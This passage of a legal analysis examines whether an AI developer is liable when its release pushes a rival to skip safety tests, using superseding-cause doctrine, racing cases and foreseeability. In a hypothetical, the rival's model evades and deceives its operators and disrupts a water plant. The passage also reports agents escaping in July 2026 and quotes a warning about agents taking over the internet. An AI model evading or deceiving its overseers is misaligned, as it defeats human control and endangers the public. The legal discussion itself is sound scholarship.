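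## When a rival's own decision cuts off the first firm's responsibility

Suppose the plaintiff has proved that A's release moved B's launch from August to June and that B dropped its tests for deceptive behaviour to meet the new date, and an expert has put a figure on the added risk. A's lawyers can still argue, without relying on economics, that the accident at the water plant was B's doing. B's directors are informed adults with their own lawyers and safety staff, and they chose to skip the tests when they could have kept to August and accepted a bad quarter. On this view, A's launch was only part of the background, like the price of chips.

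The first firm's best defence is that its rival made its own decision. Weil may have had something like this in mind when he wrote that holding Meta liable for OpenAI's haste was not plausible. But American courts do not accept this defence merely because the second actor was free to act differently.

### Free, deliberate and informed choices

The classic version comes from the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), they argued that when people ask who caused a harm, they trace back from it and stop when they reach something abnormal or someone's voluntary act. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article critical of the theory, quotes the rule that Britain's House of Lords took from it in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). If a second person makes a free, deliberate and informed choice to exploit a situation the first created, and the two are not acting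 in concert, the first is normally not criminally responsible for the result. Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who injected himself and died. The Lords held that Kennedy had not caused the death, because the man had chosen to inject himself.

Jurors will probably share the intuition. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers concludes from experimental psychology that Hart and Honoré's two main principles, abnormality and choice, are well founded.

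B's decision only partly fits the rule. Nobody threatened B's directors, and courts do not usually treat a company's decision as unfree merely because it feared losing customers. But Glanville Williams, who defended the rule in 1989, made an exception for someone under "pressure or stress resulting from the defendant's conduct", and a plaintiff would argue that A's launch put B under such pressure. A would answer that every successful product puts competitors under pressure, so the exception would leave little of the rule.

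A bigger difficulty for A is that B's directors did not intend anyone to fall ill. The man in *Kennedy* meant to inject heroin and knew what it was. B's directors carelessly dropped the tests that might have found their model's fault, so they did not know about it. Courts are less willing to let a careless act end someone else's responsibility than a deliberate one.

Hart and Honoré also accepted that a person who induces another's voluntary act can be responsible for it. The second person must know what the first said or did, act at least partly because of it, and decide to act only afterwards. Unless the first person was only giving advice, he must also have intended the second to do the act. B's internal messages could show that it knew of A's launch, acted because of it and changed its plans only afterwards. Intention is harder to prove. In the careful release and the under-tested one,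 A wanted customers and did not want B to drop its tests. In the provocative release, A wanted B to respond, but it did not intend an unsafe response unless it knew that B had no safe one.

*Causation in the Law*, an encyclopedia entry on the legal philosopher John Gardner's website, suggests why inducement matters. A wrongdoer bears more of the risk of what he gives other people a reason to do than of what he merely gives them an opportunity to do. A man who stabs someone usually remains responsible if a doctor treats the wound badly, because the wound was the reason for the treatment. A burglar is probably not responsible if the policeman who comes to investigate steals a wallet. A's launch gave B a reason to hurry. Whether it also gave B a reason to skip tests depends on whether B could have saved the time another way.

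A firm that deceives a rival can be responsible for what the rival then chooses to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005) notes that people readily say that someone who coerces or deceives another person caused what that person did, but are less ready to say this of someone who only advised or helped. If A faked its demonstration and B rushed to match a product that did not exist, B's choice would not have been informed, and A would lose much of the defence that B made its own decision.

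*Novus Actus and Beyond* objects that the theory cannot easily explain why courts often hold two people responsible for the same harm. A gunman who uses a hostage as a shield can be responsible for the hostage's death even if a police officer negligently fires the fatal shot. An attacker can be responsible for a death even if negligent doctors contributed to it. In both cases the second person acted voluntarily and may also be liable. So A cannot escape responsibility merely by proving that B was at fault.

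### The American rules

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, writes the Restatements of the law to summarise and guide court decisions. American judges rely heavily on them, but a Restatement does not bind a court that has not adopted it, and states differ over which edition they follow. Six Restatement sections matter most here.

| Restatement of Torts | The rule in plain words |
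|---|---|
| Second, section 442A | If a careless act creates or increases a foreseeable risk that something else will intervene and do harm, the intervention is not a superseding cause. |
| Second, section 447 | Another person's negligence is not superseding if the first actor should have realised that someone might act that way, if a reasonable person would not find it highly extraordinary, or if it is a normal response to the situation and not extraordinarily careless. |
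| Second, section 449 | If the likelihood that someone will act in a certain way is what made the first act careless, that person's doing so does not end responsibility, even if it is a crime. |
| Third, section 19 | An act can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's misconduct. |
| Third, section 29 | A wrongdoer is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made the act wrongful. |
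| Third, section 34 | The limit in section 29 also applies when another person's independent act helped to cause the harm. |

Suppose a caretaker leaves a block of flats unlocked overnight. This is careless because a burglar might walk in. If the burglar's free choice ended the caretaker's responsibility, the caretaker would never be responsible for the burglaries that locks are meant to prevent. By the same reasoning, which underlies section 449, if A's release was careless because B was likely to respond by skipping tests, B's decision to skip them would not end A's responsibility.

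A's liability for B's haste therefore depends on why A's release was careless. It was careless because A's under-tested model might injure people. B's haste is a different danger, so section 29 appears to exclude it. Even if skipping the tests let A launch in March instead of May, and so put pressure on B sooner, A could cite *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899). A tram driver was exceeding the speed limit when a tree fell on his tram. His speed had brought him under the tree at that moment, but the Pennsylvania court did not hold it against him, because speeding does not make trees more likely to fall. A plaintiff can reply that launching early does make B's haste more likely, because it gives competitors less time. That is a fair distinction, but the plaintiff would still have to persuade the court that firms owe it to the public to test their models partly to avoid hurrying other firms.

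The careful release, by contrast, could be called careless only because of the danger of B's reaction. If a court accepts that reason, it has already decided that B's reaction was the hazard, and under section 449 A cannot use the same reaction as an excuse. In the provocative release, A's fault is pushing B towards conduct that A knew to be dangerous, so B's conduct cannot be a superseding cause there either.

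B's free choice is therefore a strong defence for A mainly where A's alleged carelessness was unrelated to B. Where the two were closely connected, A has to show that it was not careless or that it owed no duty.

If B releases earlier by working faster, without dropping any tests, B has done nothing wrong. Under Section 447, the first actor remains responsible even for the results of many negligent reactions, and an innocent reaction is even less likely to count as a superseding cause. A's defence that B chose freely is therefore weaker when B releases early than when B cuts corners.

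Courts still differ on how to decide whether a later act cuts off earlier responsibility. Iowa adopted the Third Restatement's approach in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009), while many other states still ask whether the later act was superseding. Some judges think the superseding-cause doctrine is no longer needed now that juries can divide fault by percentages. Connecticut's highest court abandoned it in 2003 for most cases in which the later act was merely negligent. The United States Supreme Court kept it for maritime cases in *Exxon v. Sofec* (1996), which A would want to cite. An Exxon tanker broke away from its mooring off Hawaii. The captain got it clear of the immediate danger but then failed to keep track of its position and ran aground, though he, like B's directors, had had time to do better. The Court accepted that his later carelessness was the only legal cause of the loss, even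 if the people responsible for the mooring had also been careless.

### The radio contest

The closest decided case to A's provocative release is the Supreme Court of California's *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (1975). In July 1970 the Los Angeles radio station KHJ ran a contest to increase its 48 percent share of the area's teenage audience. One of its disc jockeys drove around the city in a conspicuous red car while the station announced where he was heading. The first listener to find him and meet a condition, such as answering a question, won cash.

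Robert Sentner, 17, and Marsha Baime, 19, both arrived too late at one stop and decided to follow the red car to the next. They competed for the place behind it at up to 80 miles an hour until one of them forced another car onto the central divider, where it overturned and killed the driver. Sentner told a passing policeman about the crash, drove on, caught up with the disc jockey and collected a prize. He later settled with the dead man's family, and a jury awarded them $300,000 against Baime and the station.

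KHJ argued that it was entitled to assume its listeners would not drive negligently. The court answered that nobody may assume others will avoid misconduct he ought to expect. Reckless driving by excited young contestants was the hazard that made the broadcast careless, so it could not also excuse the station. The court took this reasoning, which is the same as section 449's, from an earlier California case. KHJ also relied on the rule that nobody has a general duty to control other people. The court said this rule protects someone who fails to prevent a danger, but KHJ had created one. It made no difference that the contest had caused no earlier injuries or that KHJ had acted only through words. A would get the same answer if it argued that provocative advertising was protected speech.

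The radio station KHJ argued that if it were held liable, shops would also be liable for customers hurt while hurrying to a sale. The court disagreed because haste at a sale is incidental to the scarcity of the goods, whereas KHJ had set out to create a chase on public streets and kept urging its listeners on while on air. It could have entertained them and sold advertising with a safer contest.

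The careful release is like the sale. B hurries because A has something good to offer, and A gains nothing from the hurry itself. The provocative release is more like the contest, especially if A keeps publicly taunting B for being late. But KHJ wanted its listeners to race, while A would usually prefer B to give up. KHJ's contestants were also teenagers deciding in seconds, and anyone could see that a car chase might kill someone, whereas it is far less certain that dropping a test will hurt anyone.

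Later California courts have also read *Weirum* narrowly. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), an appeals court refused to apply it to a musician whose recordings a young man had played before killing himself, partly because the musician was not urging anyone on in real time. A product launch that B's directors discuss three weeks later is closer to a recording than to a live broadcast.

A is also a contestant, while KHJ ran the contest. The nearest equivalent to KHJ in the AI industry might be a government agency or large customer that promised a huge contract to the first firm to launch and published weekly standings. *Weirum* would help a plaintiff suing such a sponsor more than it would help one suing A. A plaintiff who wants to hold one contestant responsible for another's recklessness needs the cases about racing drivers.

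### Acting in concert

In *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968), the Supreme Court of Delaware upheld verdicts against two drivers who had raced on a public road. Robert Race and Ronald Bierczynski came down a hill almost side by side at 55 or 60 miles an hour, where the limit was 25. Race lost control and hit a car carrying Cecil Rogers and his daughter. Bierczynski stayed in his own lane and stopped about 35 feet short of the collision. Everyone who takes part in a race on a public road is liable if any of them injures a bystander, because each has encouraged the others.

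The court did not require proof that the two drivers had agreed to race. Jurors could infer a contest from how the two drove, even if Bierczynski had only kept up his speed to stop Race from passing. Six years later, in *Wyatt v. Clendaniel*, the Supreme Court of Delaware saw little independent evidence that the defendant's negligence had caused a death, but thought the evidence of racing was enough for a jury to consider. So proof of a race can fill a gap in the proof of causation, the weakest part of the case against A.

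Bierczynski was breaking the law on any view, since he admitted to driving at 45 miles an hour and racing on a public road is negligent in itself. Developing AI in competition with others is lawful, so a plaintiff could not make the cases alike just by quoting frontier developers' executives saying they are in a race. In the careful release, A is like a driver within the speed limit whom somebody else overtakes on a blind bend. The under-tested release resembles Bierczynski's driving, but only if B was also cutting its tests and each firm was doing so to stay ahead of the other.

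The Delaware court relied partly on section 876 of the Restatement, the general rule on concerted wrongdoing. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, summarises the three ways the current version makes one person liable for another's wrong. The two may act under a common design. The first person may substantially help or encourage the second's breach of duty, and section 876 requires him to know that it is a breach. Or the first may breach a duty of his own while substantially helping to bring about a wrongful result.

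A and B would have a common design if they agreed to drop the same tests or to launch on a date that neither could meet safely. Watching each other's announcements is not such an agreement. A can be liable for encouraging B only if A knows that B is behaving wrongfully, and the United States Supreme Court interpreted this kind of liability narrowly in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Victims of a terrorist attack argued that social media companies had helped the Islamic State by hosting its posts. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had not consciously taken part in the attack and had offered the group the same services as everybody else, much as A offers its model to everybody.

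The remaining route, which requires both substantial help and a breach of A's own duty, might apply if B built its unsafe model by copying A's. Suppose A carelessly left its model open to distillation and saw in its logs that B, which had no safety programme, was extracting its abilities. A would then have helped build the dangerous model, as well as giving B a reason to hurry. The plaintiff would still have to show that the help was substantial and that A's carelessness breached a duty to the people B's model injured.

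If B only imitated A's poor testing, *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) is a serious obstacle to treating the two firms as acting in concert. Women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy alleged that its manufacturers had relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing. California's highest court refused to call this concerted action, though it let the women proceed on a different theory. The court reasoned that firms in many industries borrow from one another's experience, and that treating this as concert would make almost any manufacturer liable for the defective products of its whole industry. B's copying of A's careless testing looks much more like the drug makers' conduct than like two boys speeding down a hill.

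### One racer's death and the other's guilt

Criminal courts have disagreed about whether a racer causes a death when his opponent crashes. A's criminal liability is not at issue here, but the judges also disagreed about when a competitor's choice is his own, and that question arises when a rival responds to A's release.

In *Commonwealth v. Root* (1961), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania reversed a driver's conviction for involuntary manslaughter over the death of his opponent in a road race. Root had accepted the other driver's challenge to race on a rural highway at night, and they reached speeds of between 70 and 90 miles an hour. Root was ahead and in his own lane when the other driver tried to pass him in a no-passing zone, hit an oncoming truck and died. The court held that homicide requires a more direct cause than tort law does. It distinguished an earlier case, in which a racer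 had cut in front of his opponent's car and forced it into a tree, because Root had not forced his opponent to do anything.

The judges added that Root would have been entitled to acquittal even under the tort rule. They relied on a 1937 Pennsylvania decision, under which a person who carelessly creates a danger is not liable if someone else, knowing of the danger, then causes an accident by a separate negligent act. This is about the best authority A could find, because B's directors knew that the market had become more frantic and that skipping tests was dangerous, and they skipped them anyway. But the man who died in *Root* was the competitor himself, who had chosen the risk. Pennsylvania's courts have since also relied on section 447, which is less favorable to the first actor. Justice Eagen, dissenting, thought that trying to pass was a natural reaction to a race that Root had helped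 to create.

In *State v. McFadden* (1982), the Supreme Court of Iowa rejected *Root*. Michael McFadden and Matthew Sulgrove had raced through traffic in Des Moines, and McFadden moved from lane to lane to stop Sulgrove from passing. Sulgrove lost control and crossed into the oncoming lanes, killing himself and a six-year-old girl in another car. McFadden's car did not touch either of the other cars. The court upheld his convictions for both deaths, holding that ordinary proximate cause was enough. It thought that requiring both foreseeability and recklessness would prevent unjust results.

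McFadden had argued that Sulgrove was driving recklessly before they met and would have crashed anyway. The court found enough evidence that the contest had made Sulgrove faster and more reckless, and that the crash would not have happened without it. If A says that B always cuts corners, a plaintiff could use the same argument. B's existing carelessness is no defense for A if A's conduct made B careless enough to cause an accident B would otherwise have avoided.

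The people made ill at the water plant never entered the race, so they resemble the girl in Des Moines more than the driver in *Root*, and A cannot argue that they accepted the danger. A can still argue that neither case involved a lawful activity, since Root and McFadden were both driving recklessly. The Iowa court relied on the recklessness requirement to keep its rule fair. A court that applied *McFadden* to a carefully tested product would be dropping that requirement, which is half of the safeguard.

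### Withdrawal, and time to think

McFadden also claimed to have dropped out before the crash. The Iowa court accepted that if one racer slows down and the other knows it but keeps driving recklessly, the second racer's decision may be a superseding cause. But at most about 13 seconds passed between the last point where McFadden was certainly racing and the crest of the hill just before the crash, which was too little time for Sulgrove to notice and slow down. The judges quoted an Oregon decision, *Lemons v. Kelly* (1964), which held that a racer cannot "turn his liability off like a light switch."

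A has months to act. Suppose it announces in April that it is postponing its next model and urges the other firms to take their time. B reads the announcement, discusses it and still launches in June without its tests. B's choice now looks much more like its own. The case for cutting off A's responsibility is weaker if A has only paused training while it keeps selling the model that alarmed B and winning B's customers with it. A secret pause would not help A, since B could not have responded to it.

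Even without a withdrawal, the time between A's launch and B's is one of the largest differences from the racing cases, where drivers have no time to consult anyone before a crash. Before B launches, its engineers propose a new schedule, its safety staff object, its lawyers advise and its board votes, and each of them could have stopped the launch.

An English case described in *Novus Actus and Beyond* shows how uncertain the effect of time on responsibility can be. Wallace threw acid over a former partner, leaving him severely disfigured and in constant pain. Many months later, doctors in Belgium lawfully ended his life after assessing his condition and confirming that his request to die was voluntary and well considered. The trial judge ruled that Wallace could not be guilty of murder, but the Court of Appeal disagreed and left the jury to decide whether the victim's suicide had been reasonably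 foreseeable. His considered and formally approved decision therefore did not end her responsibility as a matter of law, but the jury did not convict her of murder. A civil jury might be just as reluctant to blame A for what B's board decided after a month of meetings.

The time B takes to decide does not always help A's case, though. If B's board spent that month looking for a safe way to match A and found none, its deliberations would show how much pressure A had created. Minutes recording that B would lose most of its customers by August might weaken A's case more than a hasty decision would.

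B also has its own duties to the public. Under section 452 of the Second Restatement, a court can find that the duty to prevent a danger has passed entirely from the person who created it to someone else, because of the lapse of time or for other reasons. The rule fits A's case imperfectly, since B created the dangerous model, but it reflects the same idea that responsibility for a danger can at some point become another party's. Law aimed at AI developers strengthens that idea. Yao notes that California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report critical incidents. If B's published framework promised the tests that it dropped, B broke its own promise, and A will argue that it was entitled to rely on that promise when it chose its release date.

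Another possible intervening actor is B's model, which evaded its operators by itself. B will have trouble using this as a defence in California, because a state law that Yao describes, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability merely because the system acted autonomously. A neither developed nor used B's model, so the statute may not stop A from making the argument. The argument would still be weak, because the dropped tests were meant to catch models that deceive their operators.

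### Enabling harm and provoking it

Courts have more experience with companies that sell something a customer then misuses than with companies whose success makes a competitor reckless. Most legal writing on AI and third parties is also about misuse. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner uses his new skills to steal the contents of a digital wallet. He could not have done it without the model, but Ramakrishnan thinks it implausible that the developer should be liable just for releasing it. In another example, a university carelessly adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient gets the wrong diagnosis, the university may be liable, but the developer should not be unless it had reason to expect the university to be careless.

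This is an argument against strict liability. Ramakrishnan is equally critical of the view that a developer should never be liable in negligence for misuse, which he calls "doctrinally and normatively indefensible." He leaves open where the boundary lies, and expects judges to draw it partly by ruling that the developer owed no duty of care, which can end a case before a jury hears it.

The best comparison for A's careful release is in the passage he relies on, the official comment on section 19 of the Third Restatement. It discusses an eye-catching display beside a highway. The advertiser can foresee that some drivers will look at it and drive badly. But the display is so ordinary that a judge should first consider, as a question of public policy, whether the advertiser owes any duty to the people those drivers hit. The comment treats selling cars and guns the same way, and adds that courts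 have not required car dealers to check whether customers hold a valid licence.

The advertiser attracts attention, and some people respond carelessly, but it does not enable bad driving as a car dealer might. A's careful release affects B in much the same way. If courts hesitate to impose liability for a distracting sign, where the danger is familiar and the driver has no time to reflect, they will probably hesitate more over a product launch. Foreseeability would not be enough to make A liable, either. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), which Ramakrishnan cites, California's highest court held that employers owed no duty to prevent workers from catching Covid-19 and passing it to their families. The court accepted that such infections were foreseeable but feared the consequences of letting everyone in that position sue.

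Provoking is worse than enabling in one respect, because it gives the competitor a reason to act, as KHJ gave its listeners, while a seller who enables misuse gives the buyer only an opportunity. It is less serious in another respect, because the provoking firm contributes nothing to the thing that does the harm. B's model would be just as dangerous without A's, provided B had launched it at the same time and with the same tests. A seller can also refuse a suspicious customer, whereas firm A cannot launch publicly and keep the launch secret from B.

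Courts therefore seem likely to distinguish between a firm that wants to provoke its rivals and one that provokes them merely by doing business well. A would not be liable for its careful release, probably because a court would rule that A had no duty to slow down for B's sake. A claim over the provocative release would reach a jury only if A's own files showed that it expected a dangerous response. Liability for selling a product that other manufacturers copy raises some of the same problems, but courts have developed separate rules for it.

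### Applying the rule to risk that has not yet caused harm

Courts developed the doctrine of superseding cause to trace an injury back to its causes. Weil's N also includes catastrophes that have not happened and choices rivals have not yet made. If a drug-trial participant sued A over an accident with A's own model, the court would have to predict how B and others would respond to the release and decide which responses would be superseding. An expert could then leave the risk from the superseding responses out of N.

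In the invented example, 0.06 percentage points of the 0.1 percent induced risk came from B's dropped tests and 0.04 from rivals working faster. Suppose the court holds B alone responsible for dropping tests but considers faster work an ordinary response to A's launch. With harm of $1 trillion, N then rises from $2 billion to $2.4 billion instead of $3 billion. This is an odd result, because A pays for rivals who behave properly but not for one that behaves badly. A court might avoid it by holding that A had no duty to prevent either response.

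### Facts that would decide the question

B's choice is most likely to be superseding if its directors knew about a specific fault and launched anyway. Suppose a test had already shown the model deceiving its operators before B dropped the remaining tests. The safety staff asked the board to keep to the August launch date, but the board launched in June and told customers that testing was complete. A could fairly call that highly extraordinary, even in a competitive industry. A's argument would be stronger still if B had a safer way to respond, such as cutting prices or releasing a weaker model, or if B had its own reasons to hurry, such as a July financing deadline. A long delay after A's release would also help, especially if A had publicly slowed down and B knew it.

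B's choice is unlikely to be a superseding cause if A's files show that A knew B could meet an earlier date only by dropping the tests, and that A chose its own date to force that decision. The same is true if A agreed with B to cut testing, or misled B about what its model could do. A would not escape responsibility because B was negligent, broke a statute or must also pay. Nor would a board's approval of the June launch protect A, if the board did what A had expected.

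## What the releasing firm could have foreseen

When A launched in March, it could be almost certain that B would respond. It had some reason to think that B might drop safety tests, depending on what it knew about B. It could not have known that B's model would evade its operators in the autumn and interfere with a water-treatment plant. These three descriptions cover the same chain of events in increasing detail, and whether a court finds that A could have foreseen the harm may depend entirely on which one it uses.

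### How specific the forecast has to be

American courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted exactly how it would happen. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a drunk driver lost control of her car and hit a roadside telephone booth. The man inside saw her coming but could not open the door. California's highest court let his claim against the companies responsible for the booth go to a jury. It reasoned that they might have expected a car to run off a busy road and hit someone inside, and that this was enough despite the driver's own misconduct.

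Defendants press for a narrower description because any accident looks like a freak event once a lawyer describes it in enough detail. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects that when autonomous systems injure people, plaintiffs will describe the risk in general terms and AI developers will reply that the particular chain of events was too remote or too novel. The tactic suits AI because even a model's developers often can't explain why it did something.

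A plaintiff can also describe the harm too broadly. "AI may injure people" is foreseeable whenever anyone releases a model, so it would limit nobody's liability. "Rivals will respond" doesn't describe a harm, since B might respond by cutting its prices. Under the Restatement's rule on scope of liability, the description has to include the danger that made the release careless. In A's case, the danger is that a rival will release an under-tested model that hurts people.

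A harm can be foreseeable even if it is improbable, since a small chance of a very large harm can still call for precautions. That chance can also be the total for many events that nobody could have predicted individually. Suppose a rival's rushed model could cause a catastrophe in 1,000 ways, and A's release adds a one-in-a-million chance of each. Together they add about 0.1 percent, which is the induced risk in the drug-trial example. An insurer prices fire cover in the same way, without knowing which house will burn. N is a total over all the possible catastrophes, so A can't reduce it by showing that each one was unforeseeable.

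The last step in the chain, from an under-tested model to injured people, became much easier to foresee after OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on every frontier company to act as if this had happened to it. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Any developer that released a model after reading this would struggle to call the water plant accident an unheard-of kind of event. The dispute would be about the middle of the chain, namely whether A should have expected B to drop its tests.

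### When a rival is likely to drop tests

The releasing firm, A, had strong reason to expect a competitor, B, to rush its own release if B was a few weeks from launching, had promised its customers a date and could not finish its tests any sooner. A had much less reason to expect this if B could have cut prices instead or had a record of delaying models that failed its tests.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a small lead takes few precautions. Frontier developers know how close they are. In a passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei describes a race in which American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

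The releasing firm may have recent evidence that a rival will accept delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. OpenAI also estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. A competitor that launched a model in September could reasonably have expected OpenAI to keep its safeguards, and OpenAI did cancel a launch that month over failed tests.

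The date of the release matters because a court asks what the releasing firm could have foreseen at the time. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it had little experience to help it predict how Google would react. By February 2023, anyone launching a competing chatbot could have read in the New York Times that Google planned to accept more risk. Every well-documented response makes the next one easier to foresee, so the defence that a competitor's response was unforeseeable may fail for a later release even if it worked for an early one.

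### What executives have said about racing

Developers have been warning about races for years. OpenAI's 2018 charter, published more than four years before ChatGPT, said the company was concerned that the late stages of development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". That warning is close to the middle description.

Amodei wrote in a September 2026 essay that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make the risks of AI more acute. In November he called such a race "very real", though he argued that companies can counteract it by competing on safety. He also wrote in the September essay that building AI "too fast is reckless", which a plaintiff's lawyer would certainly quote to a jury. Recklessness is one of the usual grounds for punitive damages. In context, though, Amodei is describing one of two extremes that he says Anthropic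 has tried to avoid, so the phrase isn't an admission that Anthropic built anything too fast.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman were more positive about competition, writing that it "drives progress" and gives people choice. But they also argued that labs need shared rules so that cautious ones are not left behind, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They added that OpenAI's own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". A plaintiff could argue that OpenAI, having felt this competitive pressure itself, should expect its rivals to feel it too. OpenAI would answer that it paused despite the pressure and could expect a responsible rival to do the same.

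Some of these statements are relevant to early arrival. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment research. A firm sued over a 2023 release could cite his essay to show that losing a few months seemed to matter little then, but the essay would weaken the defense of a firm sued over a 2027 release.

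A plaintiff can use Amodei's essay against other developers as well as Anthropic, because the hearsay rule does not exclude a statement offered only to show that the defendant had been warned. A company therefore gains little by keeping its own executives quiet. But most of these statements, like Amodei's admission that being ahead speeds up the field, concern the industry as a whole and contain no prediction about a particular competitor.

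### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Some developers have published more detail about how they would respond to a competitor's release. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. But if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

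Competitors can't say they didn't know about the line, because Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it the next day. The framework also remained in use. OpenAI promised in August 2026 to revise it, but was still applying it to its newest model in *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement since.

Suppose B had adopted the same clause before A's launch. The careful release would not trigger it, because A's model had proper safeguards. The under-tested release might, if skipping two months of tests left A's model without safeguards comparable to B's. That would help the plaintiff with the earlier problem that B may have reacted to how good A's model was without knowing anything about A's tests. With the clause, B's response would depend on A's carelessness, and B's public announcement would be evidence of the connection.

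The conditions attached to the clause give A a good answer. B promised to relax its requirements only where this would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. If B kept that promise, the relaxation added little or no induced risk, and if B broke it, A can say it had no reason to expect a breach. The plaintiff would reply that B judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, when it badly wants to launch. B might also reason that its own model adds little danger once A's unsafe one is on the market. Both points are plausible, but if B dropped its tests in secret, it was not using the clause, which is then only weak evidence of B's general attitude.

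In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

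Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic kept the appendix in version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, which is apparently the latest. The summary of policy changes in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has no heading about competitors. A plaintiff would need to argue from the appendix's wording, because a company's stated reasons for changing a policy are only indirect evidence of what it will do.

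Both sides can still use those reasons. If Anthropic is in B's position, the reasons put other firms on notice that it no longer promises to stop developing regardless of what its competitors do. That makes it easier to foresee that Anthropic will keep developing, but not that it will skip a test. If Anthropic is in A's position, a plaintiff can use its words to show that it understood how one developer's conduct affects the others. Anthropic would point out that it was predicting a less safe world if a careful firm waits, which is an argument for the careful release. Nor could anyone have foreseen from the change that Anthropic would delay its next training run by at least six weeks later in the year, without waiting for its rivals.

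A published promise to relax also helps A by showing that B chose deliberately. B's board adopted the policy with legal advice and without time pressure, months before A launched anything, so A can argue that B had already decided how to behave. But B still had to decide to use the clause, and it did that after the launch. Under the Restatement rules, that decision doesn't end A's responsibility if a court accepts that A had a duty to take account of B's reaction. In that case, the clause helps the plaintiff more than it helps A.

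However, courts should be slow to accept that such a clause creates the duty. Suppose B announced that it would drop its tests whenever a competitor launched first. That threat would be a reason to act against B. If it also made every earlier launch careless, B could control its competitors' schedules by publishing it.

### Where foreseeability belongs in the claim

Foreseeability can come up at three points in a negligence claim. A judge may consider it when deciding whether A owed a duty of care. A jury then considers it when deciding whether A was careless, and again when deciding whether the harm was within the scope of liability. Abungu's article is mainly about the duty question, where a judge can end the case early.

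Most states consider foreseeability when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty, but Arizona and Wisconsin no longer do. Abungu cites law professor Jonathan Cardi's survey of every American jurisdiction, which found courts split fairly evenly over what has to be foreseeable. Some ask about the harm, some about harm to this plaintiff, some about the risk, and others about foreseeability in general. Most look closely at the facts of the particular injury, and only a handful consistently ask whether the defendant's conduct created a general category of risk.

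Abungu wants more courts to use general categories when deciding duty, treating it as foreseeable that autonomous agents may physically injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Courts would leave the detailed facts to the two later stages, so that liability does not spread too far. The justification is that developers choose to build systems that are hard to understand because those systems perform better, so a developer should not escape liability because its system did something nobody could predict.

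This works well against B but much less well against A, which did not design B's model or make any of those choices. A builds such models too and knows how they misbehave, so it can hardly claim to be surprised that an under-tested one is dangerous. But Abungu's justification gives no reason to think A could have foreseen B's decision to drop the tests.

A court could create a new category, such as the risk that a release will lead competitors to cut their testing and injure someone. That category would cover the careful release as well as the others. A would lose its best chance of ending a weak case against it early, and would have to hand over its internal files and face a jury before it could win. A narrower category might cover only firms that knew a rival could not respond safely. But the judge would then have to examine what A knew, and Abungu wants to remove that sort of factual inquiry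 from the duty stage. His proposal is therefore a poor fit for induced risk, although it may be right for injuries caused by a developer's own agents.

A might also rely on *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), the most famous American case on duty. A railway guard dislodged a passenger's package, which turned out to contain fireworks, and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen danger to someone in her position. A would argue that the water plant's customers were just as remote from A's launch. That argument works only if B's response was unforeseeable. If A should have expected an under-tested frontier model to reach the public, it should also have expected that the model might endanger almost anybody, including the plant's customers.

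Abungu's account of other scholars also raises a difficulty for Weil, who wants courts to treat harm as foreseeable if a developer could reasonably have anticipated the general risk. By that standard, the risk that a release will make competitors rush and take less care would often be foreseeable, because many executives have described it. Weil's view that Meta could not plausibly be liable for OpenAI's haste must therefore rest mainly on other grounds, such as OpenAI's freedom to choose or the length of the causal chain.

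### The foreseeability paradox

Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* starts instead from the problem that people cannot instinctively predict how an AI system will go wrong. Developers could learn to predict much of it with enough time and money for research, but they now have the least incentive to look. Rane proposes basing responsibility on how each party used what it knew, or should have found out, about the system.

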